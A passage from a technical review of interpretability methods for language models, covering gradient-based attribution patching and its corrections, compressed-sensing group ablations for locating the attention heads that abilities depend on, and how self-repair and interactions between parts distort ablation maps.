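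A single factor also leaves the order of the parts unchanged. It can't correct an estimate for one part that is far too low compared with the others, or add an effect that appears only when two parts change together. Erramilli therefore proposes a stopping rule based on what he calls the calibration dimension. The experimenter chooses in advance a series of increasingly flexible corrections and an acceptable error no smaller than the measurement noise. The calibration dimension is the smallest number of adjustable factors that brings the error on held-out changes down to that level. It is zero if the gradient map already predicts well enough, one if a single factor suffices, and two if, say, the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers need separate factors.

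Without noise, $r$ independent measurements are enough to determine $r$ factors, however many parts the map has. If no correction on the list reaches the target, more measurements of the same kind won't help, and the map needs something new, such as interaction terms or a different basis. The test has to use held-out changes, because a flexible correction can fit the changes used for calibration without predicting others.

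### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct each part's estimate separately by adding back the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$. Calculating the full Hessian $H$ is impractical for large activations, since a part with 1,000 numbers has a Hessian with a million entries. But the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation starts to move along $\delta$. The experimenter calculates the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result in a second backward pass to get $H\delta$.

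In the earlier example, $\delta = (1, 1)$ and the slopes are $2a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1$, so their dot product with $\delta$ is $3a_1 + a_2$. Differentiating this gives $H\delta = (3, 1)$, so $\delta^\top H\delta = 4$. Adding half of that to the first estimate of 5 gives the true effect, 7. The match is exact only because the example's readout is quadratic. On real models, the correction took about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching alone.

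Zhang and Wang argue that corrections based only on the curvature of the patched component will fail, because most of the error arises in later layers. They found that the curvature of the whole path from a neuron to the output was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own nonlinear function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Using a neuron's own curvature to correct its estimate gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Hessian-vector products reduced the error for neurons in Pythia-410M from 35.2 to 11.7 per cent when the change came before the neuron's nonlinear function. The method of Kramár and colleagues, which Zhang and Wang had to reimplement, gave an error of 33.8 per cent. There was little to correct for changes after the nonlinear function, where attribution patching was already accurate to about 4 per cent.

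The correction can overshoot. If $h$ rises from 1 to 3 in the tanh example, the output rises by 0.23. The slope alone gives an estimate of 0.84. The second-order term subtracts 1.28, so the corrected estimate is −0.44, which has the wrong sign and a larger error than the slope alone. The remedy is to split the change into steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each. With two steps, the estimate is 0.10. In theory, the bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps.

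Zhang and Wang tested both versions on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks included choosing the right name, as in the Alice and Bob sentence, and completing facts. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
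|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The five-step correction worked very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama but removed only a small part of the error on facts. The overshoot occurred in Pythia-410M, where the error more than doubled after one step but fell below its original level after five. With equal compute, the five-step correction and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two.

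Integrated gradients should approach the true effect as the number of points increases, but on the Pythia-410M names task its error was 17.3 per cent with 10 points and 18.5 per cent with 35. If curvature were the only problem, the error should have fallen. Some of the error may come from a mismatch between the estimates and the patching results used as a reference, and a better approximation of the slope would not remove that part.

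Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on the larger models, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction. They attribute the difference to batching, since one Hessian-vector product can cover all the parts at once. But a joint product also includes interactions between parts. If the two numbers in the earlier example belong to separate parts, the joint product assigns 3 to the first part, of which 2 comes from its own curvature and 1 from its interaction with the second. This also makes joint products useful for measuring interactions.

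To find unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In the quadratic example this reliability score is $2/5 = 0.4$. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that wrong. They suggest correcting only the flagged parts. But the score already includes the one-step correction, so flagging saves compute only if the next step needs more compute than that, as the five-step version or a real patch does.

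For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small detects repeated names, and its true effect of 0.765 ranks seventh among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold. The correction did not improve the ranking of all 144 heads, whose rank correlation with the true order was 0.568 before and 0.567 after. It helped mostly near the shortlist cut-off, and the top 20 now contained all 20 of the right heads instead of 19.

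### Correcting parts that nobody measured

In the follow-up *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use real patches to estimate the error that many neurons share on a given prompt. They patch a small sample of neurons, chosen to cover both low and high estimates, and add the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. If five sampled errors are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and 0.40, the median is −0.02, which is close to most of the errors, while the mean is 0.064, which would shift most estimates the wrong way. They use their remaining patches on the neurons with the highest estimates.

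With 256 patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the highest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover about 1 per cent of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14 to 18 per cent. The sample had to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the highest estimates, the shift made the map worse in eight of nine settings.

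They also used errors measured on earlier prompts to correct each head's average effect on new ones. This cut the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent for factual questions, but raised it by 52 per cent for the names task in Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were high, and the errors there may not have been typical.

### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching takes as much compute as attribution patching but changes the rules of the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces each slope with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back to its inputs. For a nonlinear function inside an MLP block, the coefficient is the ratio of the function's output to its input. Similarly, for the normalisation steps, which divide the residual stream by a measure of its spread,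 the backward pass treats the divisor as a constant.

For tanh at $h = 2$, the ratio is $0.964/2 = 0.482$. The estimated change from lowering $h$ to 0 is then −0.964, which is exactly right, whereas the slope gave −0.14. But for a rise from 1 to 3, the ratio predicts a change of 1.52, which is further from the true 0.23 than the slope's 0.84. The rule is therefore much more accurate for some changes than others, and only tests on real networks can show how often it improves on the slope.

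Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task in eight models. The table shows how well each method's estimates correlated with the real effects in three of these models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
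| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

Relevance patching greatly improves the estimates for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models, but it was still only a rough guide in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Correlation is also unaffected by a uniform error in scale, so a map that doubled every effect would still score 1. A map from relevance patching may therefore need calibration to predict the size of a change. The experimenter also has to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

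In Pythia-70M, relevance patching found sets of autoencoder features that reproduced the model's subject–verb agreement about as well as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps, and it needed much less computation. Zhang and Wang didn't include relevance patching in their comparison, so it isn't clear whether it or the second-order correction is more accurate on the same parts.

Good results on one model are weak evidence that gradients will work on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two robot-control models. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, too small to distinguish from zero. Attribution patching predicted that changing direction words in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the real effect was negative. Real patching on a random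 sample of parts would reveal a failure like this with little computation. Checking only the parts with the highest estimates might miss it, because this leaves out important parts with low estimates.

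## Changing many parts at once

Some readouts have no useful gradient, such as accuracy, or no gradient at all, such as a human rating or the result of running code that the model wrote. Some experimenters can run a model forwards but have no access to the backward pass. In either case, experimenters can still test the parts one at a time, but Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, and testing each on 100 problems means solving more than 100,000. If only a few heads matter, ablating heads in groups can take far fewer evaluations.

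Suppose a network has six parts and only part 5 matters. Ablating it changes the readout by −4. A sweep takes six measurements, but three are enough if the experimenter ablates parts {1, 3, 5} together, then {2, 3, 6}, then {4, 5, 6}. The responses are −4, 0 and −4. The three groups contain the parts whose numbers in binary have a 1 in the ones, twos and fours place, respectively. Part 5 is 101 in binary, so it is the only part in the first and third groups but not the second. Ten groups built this way could identify one part among 1,023.

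This works only if a single part matters. Suppose instead that parts 1 and 4 each have an effect of −4. The first group contains part 1, the third contains part 4 and the second contains neither, so the responses are again −4, 0 and −4. This explanation is therefore an alias of the one in which part 5 alone has an effect of −4. Ablating parts 1 and 4 together would separate the two, because the readout would fall by 8 if parts 1 and 4 were responsible and stay the same if part 5 were. The alias arises even though no two parts have identical columns in the table of masks $A$, because the column for part 5 is the sum of the columns for parts 1 and 4.

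### When a few measurements are enough

A map can be recovered from fewer measurements than parts only if it is sparse, meaning that only $k$ of the $n$ parts have sizeable effects. The effects must also roughly add up when parts change together, and the masks must produce different responses for different sparse maps.

Without noise, this last requirement holds exactly when every set of $2k$ columns of $A$ is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If two maps with $k$ nonzero entries gave the same responses, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and a response of zero to every mask, which independence rules out. Any two columns in the six-part example are independent, so three masks can identify one part. Identifying two parts would require every set of four columns to be independent, which is impossible with three measurements.

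Real responses are noisy, and most real maps have many small effects as well as a few large ones. Erramilli quotes a classical result for this case. Among all the maps that fit the responses to within an error $\eta$, the experimenter chooses the one whose effects have the smallest total absolute size. With suitable masks, the error of this estimate $\hat x$ is at most

$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2 \le C_0\,\eta + C_1\,\frac{\sigma_k(x)_1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

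Here $\eta$ must cover everything the additive prediction misses, including interactions. The term $\sigma_k(x)_1$ is the total absolute size of all but the $k$ largest effects, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are constants that depend on the masks.

With suitable random masks, finding $k$ important parts among $n$ takes roughly a constant times $k \log(n/k)$ measurements. For 5 important heads out of 1,024, that is $5 \times \ln(1{,}024/5) \approx 27$ before multiplying by the constant, and doubling the number of heads adds three or four. Changing one part at a time can't guarantee finding the important parts with so few measurements, because any part it skips could be important.

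### Lasso and orthogonal matching pursuit

The Lasso is a regression method that favours sparse maps. It chooses

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2m}\lVert y - \beta_0 - Ax \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1,$$

where $m$ is the number of measurements, $y$ holds the measured readouts and $\beta_0$ is the readout with nothing ablated. The first term grows as the map fits the measurements less well. The second is the total absolute size of the effects multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$, and it pushes small effects to exactly zero. In the six-part example, both explanations fit perfectly, but part 5 has a total effect of 4 and parts 1 and 4 have a total of 8, so the Lasso prefers part 5.

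A common way to calculate the answer is to adjust one part at a time:

1. Start with every effect at zero.
2. Take one part and find the effect that best fits whatever the other parts leave unexplained.
3. Move this effect towards zero by an amount that depends on $\lambda$, stopping at zero.
4. Do the same for the remaining parts, and keep cycling through them until nothing changes.

With $\beta_0 = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the first cycle gives parts 1 and 4 effects of −3.7 each and part 5 only −0.15, because the procedure reaches parts 1 and 4 first. Each further cycle moves those two effects 0.15 closer to zero and makes part 5's effect 0.15 more negative, until part 5 has an effect of −3.85 and every other part has zero. The true effect is −4, and the penalty accounts for the difference.

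Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the map by adding parts to a list:

1. Find the part whose column best matches the unexplained responses, after scaling all the columns to the same length.
2. Add that part to the list, and refit the effects of all the listed parts by least squares.
3. Subtract what they predict from the responses, and repeat until the list is long enough.

Here the match is 5.7 for part 5, 4.0 for parts 1 and 4, 2.8 for parts 3 and 6, and zero for part 2. The method selects part 5 and gives it an effect of −4, which leaves nothing to explain. It doesn't shrink the effects as the Lasso does, but it never removes a part from the list, so an early mistake stays. If parts 1 and 4 were responsible, both methods would still select part 5, because they favor sparser explanations and part 5 alone fits the data just as well.

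### Choosing the masks

A set of masks can have no exact aliases and still give poor estimates. Suppose an experimenter ablates two heads together in 49 masks, and each head without the other in one additional mask. If each accuracy measurement has a typical error of 2 percentage points, the estimated sum of the two effects has an error of about 0.3 points, but the estimated difference between them has an error of about 2.8 points. The map could easily show effects of 4 and 2 points when both are really 3. Such a set of masks is badly conditioned, which means that small errors in the responses can become large errors in the map.

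The number of parts in each mask matters too. If each mask ablates very few heads, many heads appear only once, and those that appear in the same mask are aliases. If each mask ablates too many, the model's accuracy may be zero whichever heads the mask contains.

### Heads for maths, code, swearing and rhyming

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used group ablations to find the attention heads that particular abilities depend on. They studied three Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and three Qwen 2.5 models (3 to 14 billion), with 512 to 1,920 heads per model. For maths and code, they measured accuracy on 100 problems. For swearing, they counted the swear words in answers to prompts that asked for them. Each ablation set 1 to 5 per cent of the heads to zero. They then used the Lasso to pick the five heads whose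 removal did the most damage.

They compared random masks with balanced masks. In random masks, each head has the same independent chance of ablation, so some heads are ablated more often than others. With 100 masks and a 2 per cent chance, about 13 per cent of heads are never ablated. Balanced masks avoid this by ablating every head about equally often.

The table compares these searches with sweeps on Llama 3.1 8B. It gives the percentage points lost after ablating the five heads selected by each search, with the number of evaluations in brackets. The repeated search runs a full sweep and removes the most important head, repeating until it has removed five. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems, and MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

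| Task | Repeated sweeps | One sweep | Random masks | Balanced masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 55.4 (5,120) | 47.9 (1,024) | 39.5 (200) | 48.4 (100) |
| Code (MBPP) | 20.0 (5,120) | 17.0 (1,024) | 9.4 (200) | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.9 (1,024) | 85.4 (400) | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 (5,120) | 43.4 (1,024) | 28.3 (100) | 34.5 (100) |

Balanced masks came close to a single sweep on code, matched it on maths and did much better on swearing. The paper's figure of up to 50 times fewer evaluations comes from comparing 100 evaluations with the 5,120 used by the repeated search. Compared with one sweep, the method uses about a tenth as many. Neither figure includes the evaluations needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three densities, and running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations,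 more than a full sweep of this model. The method therefore saves the most evaluations when good settings are already known or the model has many more parts.

Removing the five maths heads from Qwen 2.5 7B lowered its GSM8K score from 82.6 to 22.1 per cent, the largest fall in accuracy. The other five models lost between 23 and 41 points. Removing the code heads lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MBPP score by only about 12 points, but Qwen 2.5 14B's score fell from 36 per cent to zero. Ablating five random heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its GSM8K score by about 6 points and its score on every other test by less than 3. Replacing the maths heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros gave a similar result, a loss of 36 points compared with 41.

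### Do the heads belong to one task?

To test specificity, Bair and colleagues ran the altered models on four general benchmarks, including MMLU. The average score fell by no more than 3.7 points for any model and task, but scores on individual benchmarks could fall further. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the code heads barely changed the MMLU score but lowered the score from 80.4 to 71.3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages.

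The heads also mattered on other tests of the same ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the heads chosen with GSM8K lowered the score on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, and removing the heads chosen with the arithmetic test lowered the GSM8K score by 37. Two heads, number 21 in layer 16 and number 13 in layer 15, were chosen both times, and removing them alone lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Earlier work had found that one of these heads attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This is good evidence that the search found heads with a role in arithmetic.

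The rest of each list is less reliable. With 100 masks, the method recovered on average half of the single sweep's top two heads and a third of its top five. With 300 masks, it recovered two-thirds and about half. Bair and colleagues say the overlap is low because the weaker heads contribute little, so noise easily obscures their order. Aliases probably also reduce the overlap. In the setting used for GSM8K, each head appears in about two of the 100 masks. If those two masks are random, nearly one head in five appears in the same two masks as another head.

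Some heads affect performance on almost every task. Ablating head 29 in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81 points on maths, 63 on code and 38 on the general tests. The damaged model repeated sentences, or answered every programming question with the same function for detecting prime numbers. Bair and colleagues found such universal heads in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, usually among the last heads of the first two layers. They removed these heads from the lists before testing specificity, so the specificity of the remaining heads is partly a result of selection. Universal heads also violate the additive assumption, because once a mask contains one that reduces the GSM8K score to about 1 per cent, the other heads can hardly lower it further.

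Other heads seem to support a particular question format. In Llama 3.2 3B, ablating one head cut the MMLU score from 60.4 to 23.7 per cent, about the level of guessing, and did similar damage on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The GSM8K score fell by only 1.3 points. Researchers who searched using only MMLU could mistake this head for a store of knowledge.

Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models concentrate their abilities more strongly in a few heads. The GSM8K results offer mixed support for this. Llama 3.2 1B lost 69 per cent of its original score and Llama 3.1 8B lost 52 per cent, while Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model lost less than its 7-billion one. Transfer between tests fits the conclusion better, since changing the GSM8K heads in the 1-billion-parameter Llama lowered its arithmetic score by only 2 points.

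The paper describes the heads it found as necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, keeping the task's heads and ablating most of the others gave poor results, so the heads don't form a complete circuit. "Necessary" is a little strong, because Llama 3.1 8B still solved over a third of the GSM8K problems without them. The map shows which heads the ability depends on most, but not how the model solves the problems.

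### Twelve measurements instead of 32

Erramilli tested the same idea on the 32-part transformer trained on two hidden Markov models, with a full sweep as the reference. The map was nearly sparse, with its four largest effects accounting for 98.4 per cent of the sum of the squares of all 32 effects.

Orthogonal matching pursuit selected four parts from 12 group measurements. Its map had a correlation of 0.989 with the sweep and an $R^2$ of 0.935 on held-out group changes. Ridge regression, which penalises squared effects and so keeps every part in the map, needed 32 measurements to reach a correlation of 0.962 and an $R^2$ of 0.933. The sweep also takes 32 measurements, so measuring in groups reduced the number needed only when the method also assumed sparsity.

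The saving may be smaller than 20 measurements. Erramilli used separate masks to decide how many parts the map should keep, and he doesn't report whether the 12 include them. In the calibration experiment on the same network, he set aside 24 masks for this purpose. If he also used 24 here, in addition to the 12, the total would be 36, more than the sweep needed.

A share of squared size can also make a map look sparser than it is. If the four large effects are 1 each and the other 28 are about 0.05 each, the 28 account for only 1.6 per cent of the total squared size. But if they all have the same sign, they add up to 1.3, which is more than any one of the large effects. A mask that contains many of them could then give a large response without containing any important part.

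### When the saving disappears

If one part in ten matters, $k\log(n/k)$ is $0.23n$. In the GSM8K search, Bair and colleagues used about four times as many masks as the formula gives for five heads. At that rate, mapping a network where a tenth of the parts matter would take nearly as many group measurements as a sweep.

Maps of small parts may be much denser than this method can handle. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured what individual neurons and attention channels add directly to the predicted token's logit in 18 models. Contributions against the token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution, so most of the positive and negative contributions cancelled. A few dozen components explain a prediction when measured against the net total, but it takes 3,000 to 200,000 when measured against the total absolute size. The error bound for sparse recovery uses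 absolute size, so the higher count matters here. Direct contributions aren't the same as ablation effects, but the result is a reason not to assume that a method that works for heads will also work for individual neurons.

Group measurements can still be worthwhile for dense maps, even though they don't reduce the number of measurements needed. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablated random groups of parts in image classifiers and fitted the effects by ordinary regression, without assuming sparsity. This took 50,000 measurements for a network with 2,306 parts and 200,000 for one with 82,944. On a third network, ResNet-50, the map's predictions for the removal of 5 per cent of the parts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real outcomes, compared with 0.34 for a map from single ablations. The regression is better suited to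 predicting joint changes because it estimates a part's average effect when other parts are missing too, whereas a single ablation gives the part's effect when everything else is working.

Experimenters sometimes try a simpler search, in which they ablate half the parts, discard that half if nothing changes, and keep dividing the half that matters. This fails when effects within a group cancel, because the search could then discard a helpful and a harmful part together. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, showed that some heads help performance and others harm it. They screened each head separately, tested combinations of up to three from the best ten, and then checked the chosen combination on new questions. Removing the chosen heads improved accuracy in all 12 model-task pairs, most of all in SmolLM3, whose arithmetic score rose from 70.4 to 83.5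 per cent.

Backup parts cause a similar problem. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which removes neurons from networks constrained by a map of a brain's wiring, reports that removing two neurons can make a network fail a task even though it can do without either one alone, so the search can't rely on the usual count of about $k \log n$ tests. When the search finds several groups that seem removable, it tests them again together, and if that fails, it removes them one at a time. An additive map fitted to random masks also misses such pairs. SPEX and ProxySPEX add terms for interactions, but the masks must then separate pairs of parts as well as single parts.

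When gradients are available, they are usually a better first step. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with several group methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One method estimated a part's effect as the average response of random groups that contained it minus the average response of groups that didn't. In the six-part example, this gives part 5 the right effect of −4 but gives part 1 an effect of −2, because part 1 shares its only group with part 5. Using many more random groups would average out this error. Other methods patched fixed blocks of parts and then searched inside the blocks with large effects. Attribution patching found the most important parts with less computation than any of the group methods.

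Kramár and colleagues still used random groups to check the gradient map. They set aside the 1,024 parts with the highest estimates and patched random groups of the rest. They used the responses to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the gradients could have missed. This check doesn't require a sparse map, but it assumes that effects roughly add up.

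## Measuring how parts depend on one another

An additive map predicts the effect of a joint change by adding up the separate effects, so it is wrong when one part's effect depends on what another part is doing. For example, if either head A or head B alone is enough to produce the right answer, ablating each one separately has zero effect. The map then predicts that ablating both will also have zero effect, even if doing so lowers the margin by 1.

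Fitting an additive map to joint changes doesn't solve the problem. The margin falls by 0 with both heads in place, 0 without A, 0 without B and 1 without either. The best additive fit to these four numbers predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Each prediction is off by 0.25, and repeating the measurements won't reduce this error. Yet the fit's $R^2$ is 0.67, which an experimenter could easily accept as a fair result for a noisy network.

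The map lacks a term for the interaction. If $\Delta(A)$ is the fall in the margin after removing A, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = \Delta(A \text{ and } B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B).$$

The interaction is 1 for the two heads above and 0 for parts whose effects simply add up. If the answer needs both heads, all three falls are 1 and the interaction is −1. Suppression, like backup, gives a positive interaction, which was 0.2 in the earlier example of head 5 cancelling some of what head 2 adds. To tell the two apart, the experimenter also has to look at the separate effects. Removing a backup head alone does little, while removing a suppressing head raises the margin.

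Gradients can miss interactions completely. If the readout is $h_1h_2$ and both activations are zero, the gradient with respect to each activation is also zero. Raising either activation alone leaves the readout at 0, but raising both to 2 increases it to 4. Erramilli proves more generally that no number of gradients or single-part measurements can distinguish a network with such a term from one without it.

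### Self-repair

Interactions of this kind appeared early in the study of the Alice and Bob task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small performs the task with 26 attention heads in seven classes. Removing some of these heads made others matter much more. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

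McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled out dropout as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's attention output with outputs from other prompts and measured each later layer's direct contribution to the leading token's logit. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. The late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so an ablation map would greatly understate what those layers normally contribute.

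In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how common self-repair is on ordinary text by ablating one head at a time in models from several families. They compared the total change in the right token's logit with the head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to that logit through the final vector. If the direct effect is 0.5 and ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. On average, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

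Some of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before calculating the logits, the network divides the final vector by a measure of its spread. Removing a head often makes this divisor smaller, which enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, this rescaling makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. It is a side effect of the ablation, and an experimenter can prevent it by holding the divisor at its normal value. Zero ablation is especially likely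 to cause it. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the divisor shrank every time with zero ablation and 91 per cent of the time with resampled ablation.

Other repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of what a head adds and cancel less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for a tenth or more of one head's direct effect. But the neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers of a particular head on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. A map averaged over many prompts would therefore show only a weak interaction between that head and any one neuron, even if repair were strong on each prompt.

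Self-repair is less of a problem for finding important parts than for measuring how important they are. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so a head can still stand out when its loss is partly repaired. A head whose loss is fully repaired would be missed.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for later layers cancelling earlier ones in normal runs, without experimental intervention. They compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart showed no opposition on average.

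Patrawala and colleagues then varied how much of one layer's contribution the next layer received. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened almost in proportion. The next layer was therefore responding to the earlier one. It cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this.

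If these corrections affect the readout, the effects of ablating layers separately won't sum to the effect of ablating them together, for the same reason as with a suppressing head. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern of correction between neighbouring layers, so it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

### A column for every pair

An experimenter can represent interactions by adding a column to the table of masks for each pair of parts. The entry in that column is the product of the two parts' own entries, so the equation for one measurement becomes

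$$\tilde y = \sum_i a_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} a_i a_j \Gamma_{ij} + w,$$

where $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the interaction between parts $i$ and $j$. In the first example, $x_A = x_B = 0$ and $\Gamma_{AB} = 1$ fit all four measurements exactly. The equation is still linear in the unknowns, so the Lasso and orthogonal matching pursuit work as before.

The number of unknowns grows quickly, however. With 64 parts there are 2,016 pairs and 2,080 terms in all. Masks that separate the parts may also fail to separate the pairs. If a set of masks always removes heads $i$ and $j$ together, the columns for $i$, $j$ and the pair are identical, so a joint effect can't be distinguished from two separate ones. If the masks never remove them together, the pair's column contains only zeros and the interaction can't be estimated. Some masks need to remove each head without the other, and some need to remove both.

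Erramilli tested the method on an artificial response function with 64 parts and only four terms. Two terms were effects of single parts, one was an interaction between two parts with no separate effects, and one was an interaction that imitated redundancy between two parts. With 256 nearly noiseless group measurements, orthogonal matching pursuit with pair columns predicted the responses to new masks almost perfectly. Every additive method, including gradient maps with fitted correction factors, had an $R^2$ below 0.5 on the same test.

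Erramilli required an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 on held-out masks and recovery of at least 99 per cent of the real pairs. The method met both conditions with 64 measurements for pushes of size 5 and 72 for pushes of size 8, whereas measuring every pair separately would take 2,016. This reduction depends on the artificial function having only four real terms and on the experimenter having chosen the right parts, neither of which is guaranteed in a trained network.

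Finding the right pairs was also easier than estimating their strength. With 96 measurements and pushes of size 5, the method could do both when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. At 0.05 it still found the right pairs, but its estimates were too inaccurate to predict new responses well. An experimenter could use such a map to choose which heads to study together, but not to predict what would happen after removing them.

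In another version, Erramilli used fitting masks that changed an irrelevant part in the same pattern as a relevant one, so either could explain the responses. Checking the candidates on independent masks, where the two parts no longer changed together, ruled out the irrelevant one. Erramilli did not test the harder case in which a false pair changes in the same pattern as a real pair.

### Measuring interactions from curvature

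An experimenter with access to gradients can use Hessian-vector products, which measure how every part's slope changes as the activations move in a chosen direction. If moving part 3 changes the slope of part 17, the two parts interact. One product gives the changes in all 64 slopes, so it provides more information than a group measurement, which gives one number.

On the artificial function, 12 such products were enough for pushes of size 5 and 24 for pushes of size 8, plus one ordinary backward pass for the separate effects. Without the separate effects, using only the pair terms, the map still found the right pairs, but its $R^2$ was only 0.36 for the smaller push and 0.60 for the larger.

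This test favoured the method because the function was exactly quadratic, so its curvature was the same everywhere. Backup in a real network may look quite different. Suppose two heads each supply 2 units of a signal and the readout is $\tanh$ of the total. Removing one head lowers the readout from 0.999 to 0.964, a drop of 0.035, while removing both lowers it to 0. The interaction is therefore $0.999 - 2 \times 0.035$, or about 0.93. But with both heads present the total is 4, where the curve is almost flat, and the curvature there predicts an interaction of only 0.01. An experimenter looking for backup would have to measure the curvature at several points on the way to full removal, or make some real joint changes.

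### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Listing every interaction becomes impractical if larger sets of parts matter, because a hundred parts form 4,950 pairs but more than 75 million sets of five. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) developed a way to search such sets without listing them. They applied it to the words of a prompt, replacing some with a blank marker and measuring the output. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately gave positive scores to "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX found that the two words work together as a double negative.

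SPEX describes the response with a Fourier transform,

$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle} F(k),$$

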